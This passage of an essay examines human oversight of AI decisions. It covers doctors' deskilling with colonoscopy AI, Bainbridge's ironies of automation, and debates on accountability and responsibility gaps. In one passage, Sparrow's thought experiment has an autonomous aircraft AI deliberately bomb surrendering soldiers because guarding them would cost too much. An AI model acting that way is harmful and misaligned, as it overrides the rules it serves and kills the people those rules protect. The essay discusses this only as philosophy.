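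The calculation also counts every error equally, though some matter much more to patients than others. Suppose the 40 errors she catches are mostly missed heart attacks, and the 90 she introduces are mostly unnecessary blood tests. Her final say would then do much more good than harm. It reduces total harm as long as the errors she prevents are, on average, more than 90/40 = 2.25 times as serious as the errors she causes. A hospital can estimate whether they are, but only if it records what the system recommended, what the doctor changed, and the final diagnosis.

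Dividing the cases between doctor and system is sometimes better than having both work on every case, which is roughly what Agarwal and colleagues recommended for radiology. Suppose the system has high confidence in its diagnoses for 800 of the 1,000 patients and diagnoses 95% of them correctly. It has low confidence for the other 200 and diagnoses 70% of those correctly, so its total is 760 + 140 = 900, as before. If the doctor diagnoses those 200 herself, without seeing the system's answers, and gets her usual 80% right, the total rises to 760 + 160 = 920. This beats every other arrangement so far except one in which she exactly follows accurate warnings. But the calculation assumes that the low-confidence cases are no harder than usual for her, and the arrangement leaves 800 patients with a diagnosis that no doctor has considered.

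Many patients would object to that regardless of the figures, and a hospital may want a doctor to sign so that somebody has to answer for the result. Those are reasons to keep her in charge, but they don't improve her ratio. Her ability to catch errors depends on a skill she uses less often as the system takes over more of the work. If that skill fades, she may catch only 20 errors instead of the 40 she catches today.

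## Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors' skills may fade when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and watches a screen for growths that could turn into cancer.

Several companies sell software that analyses the same picture. Rosenbluth explains in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the software draws a box around a possible growth in real time. The doctor then looks at the spot and decides what to do about it.

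The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to get less bowel cancer later. The rate counts patients rather than adenomas, so a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all four.

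### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the equipment switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared how doctors did in unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the AI.

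The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The first two rows below show the main comparison, which covers 1,443 patients.

| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% of the earlier rate of 28.4%.

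Summaries often confuse these figures. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote that performance fell "by 6·0%", which makes the drop sound much smaller than it was. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* claims in its headline that doctors with AI missed 22% of the lesions they used to find easily. But the fall was in examinations without AI, and nobody counted missed lesions. The 22% may come from an early version of the results, which *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives as a relative fall of 22.2%.

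### Other explanations

The last row of the table, which gets less attention, shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they had stopped searching carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But something unrelated to AI could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without it.

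One possible cause is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

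Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether patients had alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and there was no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

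The researchers also argue that three months is too short for such experienced doctors' skills to change by themselves. That is reasonable, but it also weakens their own explanation, because three months is a short time in which to lose a skill, and these doctors lost little practice, since they still did 648 examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the fall, a change of habit seems more likely than deskilling in the strict sense. Doctors who had got used to waiting for a box may have searched less actively without one. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. According to Centrum.cz, Romańczyk has said that the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and that it did not check whether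 the fall reversed.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop at several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". The rate did fall at all four centres, but very unevenly. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls. As the researchers acknowledge, this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In their reply to the letters, they describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

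### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found that neither experienced nor less experienced doctors were detectably worse at finding growths after using AI than before. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

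For the experienced doctors, the plausible range is from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The AI gave these doctors no detectable help while it was on. They may have mostly ignored it, which would have given them little reason to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any harm may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, any loss of skill would be temporary, but that would not help patients at a hospital that keeps switching between using AI and working without it.

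A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared colonoscopies with and without AI over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large loss of skill, although gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a modest one.

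Much less is known about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees taught with AI later did better on quality measures, but it covered only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a recent review of trials, identifies how these doctors later perform without AI as the priority question for research.

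### How often the AI must be on

Even if AI caused the whole Polish fall, patients could still gain overall, because AI generally raises detection while it is on. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. Results vary a good deal between trials. That paper's own trial found no significant gain, while a Danish one, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a gain of 12.5 points.

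Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6.0 points when it is off. If it is on for a share *f* of examinations, doctors find adenomas in more patients than before when

8.1*f* > 6.0(1 − *f*)

*f* > 6.0 / 14.1 ≈ 0.43

So the AI would have to be on for at least 43% of examinations. That figure may be too low, because the gain of 8.1 points comes from comparing examinations with and without AI in the same trials, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse than usual without AI. If their unaided detection rate had already fallen by the full 6.0 points, AI raised detection only 2.1 points above its original level, and it would have to be on for 6.0 / 8.1 = 74% of examinations. On the Polish figures alone, even constant use would not be enough, since the detection rate with AI (25.3%) was lower than the original rate (28.4%).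 If using AI does not make doctors worse without it, any amount of use helps, provided the AI raises detection while it is on.

Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily prevent many more cancers. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 routine colonoscopies, found that AI mainly helped doctors find very small adenomas and made no detectable difference to advanced ones, which are more likely to become cancer. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy without AI didn't change either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*, an American expert panel estimated that AI would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people, and declined to recommend for or against it.

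A hospital could pass the 43% or 74% mark by leaving the AI on all day. Its doctors would then need their unaided skill only when the software failed or missed something.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that is a difficult position. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control from operators.

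Her argument starts with the designer, who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after a long spell of only watching may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Knowledge also fades, because people recall things less easily when they rarely use them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade.

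The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She may not know what the process has been doing, either. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

Watching is no easier, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

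Finally, companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If it processes more information than she can, and does so faster, she can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the computer may have been installed to improve on her judgement. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

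Colonoscopy only partly fits this argument. The doctor still steers the camera and sees everything the software sees, so she has plenty to do. She can also check whether an alarm is false by looking inside the box. A growth without a box is harder, because she will find it only if she searches as carefully as she would without AI. The software can't mark what the camera never shows, and Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov note in another letter to the journal that current devices don't warn doctors when they may have left part of the bowel wall out of view.

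### Responsibility for a fading skill

A hospital that makes a doctor responsible for checking the AI is relying on a skill that using the AI may weaken. She may not notice the decline, because any cancer that develops from an adenoma she misses may not appear for years. Her own detection rate won't help much either. She would need about 800 unaided examinations from before she started using AI and another 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish researchers came close to those numbers only by pooling the work of 19 doctors.

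Blame usually requires knowledge as well as control. Any doctor who has read about the Polish study knows that her skill might fade, and could reasonably ask her hospital to check. But the hospital has the records of all its doctors and decides how often the AI is on. If it never checks those records, much of the blame for an unnoticed decline should fall on its managers.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without doing harm. The stethoscope, for example, replaced earlier ways of examining the heart and lungs. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, thinks AI is different because it needs human oversight for as long as it is in use. It can get worse after it is trained, as conditions change. If he is right, hospitals can let doctors lose the ability to find growths without AI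 only if they have another way to tell when the AI is missing them.

### Practising without the tool

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose that doctors have scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline. They add that doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may put more into examining the whole bowel wall, so not every change is a loss.

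They proposed these sessions without testing them. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The doctors in the Polish study already had regular days without AI, and their detection rate on those days fell. If AI caused the fall, this suggests that switching it off from time to time is not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, but their unaided rates did not fall. Neither group was doing deliberate practice, in which doctors try to improve and find out what they missed.

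Unaided sessions with real patients also leave some adenomas undetected. If AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate and a hospital turns it off for one examination in ten, doctors will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this and could immediately show doctors which growths they had overlooked. But it would give them no practice in steering the camera, so a doctor could become very good at spotting growths on a recording and still leave part of a real patient's bowel unexamined.

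## The argument that a computer cannot be held accountable

Suppose a hospital had software that found growths better than its doctors did and reliably reported its own failures. It would then matter much less if the doctors' skills faded. Many people would still want a doctor to make the decisions, because software can't be held accountable for them.

The best-known statement of this view is a single page in capital letters, supposedly from an IBM training course in 1979. Its argument is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

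Nobody has been able to authenticate the page. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it said it came from internal training in 1979, and later said a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The date therefore depends on one person's word. Nobody knows who wrote the page, what the trainer said about it, or which decisions counted as management decisions, so the argument cannot rely on IBM's authority.

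### The missing premise

The page gives one premise and a conclusion, with nothing to connect them. The simplest repair is this:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Only someone who can be held accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The first premise is fairly safe if accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences. A program can print reasons for refusing the baker a loan, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose.

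The second premise needs more support. The usual reason for it is that somebody should answer for a decision that harms people. But that person doesn't have to be the one who made the decision. The baker may not mind whether the loan officer, her manager or the bank answers to him, as long as one of them does. If that is the reason, the argument has to be longer:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
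2. Somebody must be accountable for every management decision.
3. When a computer makes a decision, no person is accountable for it either.
4. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The conclusion now depends on whether people really stop being accountable when they hand a decision to a computer.

### Impossible or wrong?

People who defend the ban often say that responsibility cannot be outsourced. They may mean that outsourcing it is impossible, because whoever delegates a decision stays answerable for it, or that it is wrong, because some decisions should not be delegated.

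These claims don't support each other. If the bank stays answerable for every refusal its program issues, then somebody is accountable whenever the program decides, so the longer argument fails and the ban would need some other justification. Anyone who bases the ban on accountability alone has to believe that responsibility can disappear when people delegate, which seems to contradict the slogan.

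The slogan still makes sense as a warning, because a manager who expects to answer for a program's mistakes has a reason to choose it carefully. But the warning doesn't give her a reason to avoid programs she has chosen carefully.

### Employees and companies

Managers often hand decisions to other people, so delegation is a good test of both claims. When a branch manager lets the officer approve loans of up to 20,000 euros, the officer becomes answerable for those loans, while the manager remains answerable for choosing, training and supervising her.

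Suppose the officer takes a bribe from a rival bakery to refuse the baker, and hides it well. The manager is still accountable for the refusal and has to explain it to her superiors, and the bank is still liable and may have to compensate the baker. But if the manager supervised carefully, few people would blame her, and most of the blame would fall on the officer. If a program wrongly refuses the baker instead, and nobody was careless in building or using it, there is no officer to blame.

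Accountability is also not enough to make delegation acceptable. A court clerk can explain her actions and lose her job over them, but a judge still shouldn't let her pass sentence.

Companies raise a different problem for the argument, because courts can fine a company even though it can't feel remorse or go to prison. In many countries an employer must also pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The philosopher Christian List has argued that some AI systems may be similar enough to such group agents to bear a kind of moral and legal responsibility, as Danaher (2022) recounts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If List is right, even the premise that a computer can never be held accountable is open to doubt. But fines affect companies because the people who run and own them want to keep the money,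 and a program has no such people inside it. If the law gave a program a fund to pay damages, whoever filled the fund would bear the cost.

The law can therefore keep liability with an organisation that uses a computer. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a Blog of the APA post that also starts from the IBM page, the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a proposal Helen Nissenbaum made in the 1990s. Nissenbaum wanted software developers to be strictly liable for their products, even when they have done nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials can be.

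Goetze thinks that legal rules are only a partial solution, and compares the people who build and use a system to parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents should apologise, explain and repair the damage, though nobody blames them as if they had broken it themselves. Similarly, a bank's staff should explain their program's decisions and correct its mistakes. Goetze adds that they should replace a program whose decisions nobody can explain, which would rule out many current systems.

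### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to letting computers make some decisions on other grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, a form of calculation that a computer can in principle be programmed to do, from choosing, which requires judgement. Judgement draws on a person's values and experience and can weigh things that have no common measure.

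The bank's program decides by comparing a score with a cut-off, while the managers choose how many sound businesses they are willing to turn away to avoid one bad debt.

Weizenbaum granted that a computer might reach correct verdicts in court, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. On this view, letting a computer pass sentence would be wrong even if a government minister promised to answer for the result. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* similarly contrasts calculation with judgement, which it associates with imagination and empathy. It warns that people may come to equate what is right with what a calculation gives as the correct result.

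In practice it can be hard to tell deciding from choosing. A human loan officer who applies the bank's rules mechanically is only deciding. And if a program has learnt from thousands of past loans how much a missed payment should count against a baker, that weighting settles a question of value that nobody at the bank considered.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) proposes a narrower ban based on a distinction between original and derivative decisions. A sports federation makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them. Alrawashdeh imagines a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. Computers may therefore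 make derivative decisions, provided that a person answers for the original ones.

This distinction works fairly well for a program that follows written rules. But Alrawashdeh counts judges' rulings as derivative, so it seems to permit the computer judges that Weizenbaum objected to. It also gives little guidance about programs that work out their own rules.

### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such programs can leave nobody responsible. In outline:

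1. People are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine controls how it behaves, and gives the operator control by specifying what it will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.
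5. So no person is responsible for it.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

He gives the example of an office tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors. It may therefore have been working exactly as its maker intended, even though the maker couldn't have predicted this delay.

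The gap widens as programmers give up control. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find any mistake by reading them. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers must test it to learn what it does. If the network keeps learning in use, those test results go out of date.

Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check each result. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

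The weak point in this argument is the step from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of responsibility. The maker couldn't foresee this particular delay, but it knew that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting. Similarly, a bottling plant may know that one bottle in 100,000 will burst, but not which one. People still hold the plant responsible for keeping the number low and warning its customers.

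Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. He also says that a lift's good average performance doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when one occurs. That is true, but people often take responsibility for a risk without being able to predict each accident.

The argument is also weaker for machines that don't learn while in use. A bank's scoring program, for example, may not change between updates. The bank can then test it on old applications, even if nobody can follow its calculations, and failing to do so would be ordinary negligence.

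Finally, Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A legislature could make the lift company pay for missed meetings without finding anyone to blame. In one of Matthias's own examples, which doesn't involve machine learning, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

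### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar argument to reach a ban, though only for weapons. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here. Sparrow's argument goes as follows:

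1. A way of fighting is just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they were careful and disclosed the risks, because an autonomous weapon makes choices that they can neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because his orders don't determine whom the weapon kills if it really chooses its own targets.
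4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

In the fourth step, he considers docking a robot's wages or locking it up, but says these would be punishments only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot that could suffer like this would be a moral person. Its destruction would then be as serious as a soldier's death, and armies would lose their main reason for sending robots to war.

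He grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects battles to become too fast for people, and an enemy can cut the radio link between the weapon and its overseer. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may know a target only as an icon that an AI system has labelled hostile. The pilot, like the loan officer with ninety seconds for each letter, then approves a decision with little means of judging it.

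The argument's most doubtful step is excusing the officer. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible. But most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle for the killings that follow, partly because he knew he couldn't control them. An officer who deploys an unpredictable weapon may be reckless in the same way.

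Sparrow replies that this would be unfair to the officer, since it holds him responsible for actions he didn't control. That is persuasive only if he acted reasonably in sending the weapon. If it had passed years of tests and killed fewer surrendering soldiers than human pilots do, then nobody was reckless, and Sparrow may well be right that nobody is to blame for the bombing. But banning such weapons would then put surrendering soldiers in more danger so that someone could be held responsible for their deaths, and many of them would probably prefer the lower risk of being killed.

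Other philosophers have tried to find someone who can answer for these weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does. A general who accepted this responsibility could be made to explain an atrocity or resign over it. But accepting it wouldn't make him guilty, just as a mother doesn't become guilty of her son's theft by offering to go to prison for him.

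### Closing the gap or leaving it open

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides the replies into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that there is a gap, some think it exists but is not much to worry about, and others think it is a serious problem.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) doubts that machines create a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises his argument, there is no gap if people can trace the harm to a responsible human. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

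The second half of this argument seems hasty. Nobody looks for a culprit when lightning strikes a bakery, but a bank chose to use its program and makes money from it. The baker can therefore reasonably expect something from the bank, even if nobody there deserves blame.

What he can expect depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Danaher describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five gaps in responsibility. The last column is about whether lawmakers or employers could fill each gap by making a rule.

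| Gap | What is missing | Could a rule fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Someone to pay for the harm | Yes, through liability or insurance |
| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm publicly | Yes, by naming a person or office |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent harm | Yes, by assigning the duty |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Only if somebody breaks the rule |
| Virtue | Someone with the habit of taking responsibility | Not directly |

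Assigning duties can create blame where there would otherwise be none. If the bank names an employee to review complaints and she ignores the baker's, she is at fault. But if everybody at the bank does what they should and the program still confuses the baker with a bankrupt person of the same name, nobody is to blame, and no rule can fairly change that.

This may not matter much. The baker can still get his money, an explanation and a corrected record. If the program also makes fewer mistakes than loan officers did, applicants as a group are better off. But Alrawashdeh argues that victims can find it empowering to look the person who harmed them in the eye and say "you have wronged me". How much weight that deserves depends on how important resentment is to responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon identify this as a key question from much older debates.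 Even if Alrawashdeh is right, it would be cruel to give the baker an innocent employee to resent.

Danaher goes further, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person does wrong whichever option she picks. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. People may tell themselves that such a choice wasn't really tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. All of these responses have drawbacks. Danaher thinks passing the choice to a machine can have smaller drawbacks, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

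Some philosophers deny that there are tragic choices. If the doctor can't save both patients, they argue, she had no duty to save both, or perhaps she ought to save the one with more good years ahead. Danaher replies, following the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, that the conflict still feels real to the person who faces it. The feeling doesn't prove that she did anything wrong, but it is a burden, and relieving it is a large part of his case for machines.

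Even with a machine, however, someone still has to choose how a hospital's program ranks patients, and that choice may determine what happens to thousands of people instead of one. Danaher acknowledges that some designs make tragic choices worse and claims only that responsibility gaps are sometimes good. Mistaking the baker for someone who had gone bankrupt wasn't a tragic choice, so a bank that welcomed a gap there would only be sparing itself trouble.

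### Bearing the moral weight

Some philosophers think that people owe it to each other to carry the burden that Danaher wants to relieve. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes this argument about doctors and judges, who have duties to particular patients and defendants:

1. People are entitled to recognition respect, which means being taken seriously as moral equals simply because they are human moral agents.
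2. When a decision will change someone's life, this requires a person to bear its moral weight, by endorsing it for that individual with an awareness of what it will mean for him.
3. A computer can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving the decision to a computer therefore fails to respect him, even if the decision is correct.

The argument applies even to correct decisions, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone is to blame for wrong ones. Susienka also thinks that delegation degrades the people who delegate, because they stop exercising their moral capacities. A judge who has to sentence people herself may come to ask whether the law is fair. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public debate.

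She thinks someone who only reports a computer's conclusion has not taken responsibility for it, even if they sign off on it. She also doubts that overseers would often overrule the system.

But human decisions often fall short of this standard too. A judge who gets through forty cases in a morning may bear very little moral weight for any of them. Sparrow faced a similar objection when he later argued that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replied that widely accepted weapons also fail to express it. Susienka can consistently say that the hurried judge also fails the defendant. Her argument then supports giving judges more time as much as it supports keeping computers out of court.

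She overstates her case when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who tells a patient that an operation succeeds nine times out of ten tells him something useful about his own prospects. Humans also rely on their experience of similar people when they judge an individual. Her complaint is stronger when a program ignores facts that set someone apart, such as the baker's loyal customers.

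Showing patients respect by giving a doctor the final say can lead to more misdiagnoses if the computer is more accurate. In the earlier invented example, it led to 50 more than letting the system work alone. Those 50 patients might not feel respected if they knew why they had been misdiagnosed. A hospital could avoid some of this conflict between respect and accuracy by letting the system make the diagnosis and having the doctor work out with the patient what to do about it. Choosing between a long, painful treatment and a shorter life depends on what the patient values, and that is when he most needs someone to take his situation seriously.

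### Deferring against one's own judgement

Some philosophers are more concerned about a person who keeps the job of deciding but defers to the machine. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak and strong automation bias. The loan officer who never opens the file shows the weak form, which they regard as negligence. The one who reads it but defers to the score shows the strong form, which they regard as a kind of deference where a person treats the system as a better authority than herself.

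Jovchevski and colleagues give their own example of a loan officer. An applicant has an irregular but legitimate income, and the officer thinks, without much confidence, that the applicant is probably creditworthy. The AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but follows the rating and refuses the loan because the system has usually been right. If the refusal turns out to be a mistake, Jovchevski and colleagues consider it biased despite the officer's lack of confidence, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

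They also discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 cases they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. The experts presumably had similar reasons for deferring in both sets of cases, so it seems unfair to call the deference biased only when it turned out badly. The loan example is more convincing because the officer knew about the flaw before he decided.

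Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias interferes with a person's autonomy, her ability to act on her own beliefs and values. A loan officer acts against her own assessment if she refuses an applicant she believes is creditworthy. Over time, too much trust in the system may also stop her from seeing herself as someone entitled to decide. They say the bias also compromises her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. If a bank employs her to judge applications and she doesn't use her judgement, the applicant doesn't get the consideration that her role is supposed to provide.

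They accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people at something they can't check. So the autonomy argument is strongest when someone defers out of habit. An officer who has thought about when to trust the system, and follows it for that reason, is exercising her autonomy.

Holding people accountable for decisions can make them defer to a tool instead of exercising the judgement that others want from them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict people's behaviour but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. American doctors use a system called NarxCare to assess the risk of prescribing opioids, and those who depart from its recommendations may be labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences.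 People in this position may follow a system they distrust because they expect less trouble for following a wrong recommendation than for making their own mistake.

This account gives little support to a general ban. If a bank removed the loan officer, nobody would have a duty to judge, so the program could not interfere with one. The argument applies when an organisation gives someone that duty, or ought to, and then makes it difficult or risky to carry out.

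### A condition instead of a ban

The version of the IBM argument that holds up best sets a condition for letting computers decide:

1. People are owed someone who can explain a decision that seriously affects them, correct it if it is wrong and make good the harm.
2. A computer can't do all of this by itself.
3. So nobody should let a computer make such a decision unless a person or organisation has taken on these duties and is able to carry them out.

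This doesn't require anyone to be blameworthy, so Tigard and Danaher's doubts about blame don't defeat it. On this view, staying answerable is also something an organisation has to arrange and can fail to.

Under this condition, the bank may let its program refuse the baker if he can take his complaint to someone with access to his file, time to read it and authority to reverse the refusal. Being able to reach only an officer who has ninety seconds for each letter and needs a manager's approval for every exception would not be enough, even if her contract made her responsible for the result.

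Susienka's argument supports a stricter rule that covers fewer decisions. A defendant who faces prison has reason to want a judge who has made up her own mind about him, and a good complaints procedure wouldn't give him that. If a program were clearly less likely to convict the innocent, he might reasonably prefer it. But he could still want a judge to decide his sentence, since that depends on what he deserves as well as on what he did.

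## Handing over moral and personal choices

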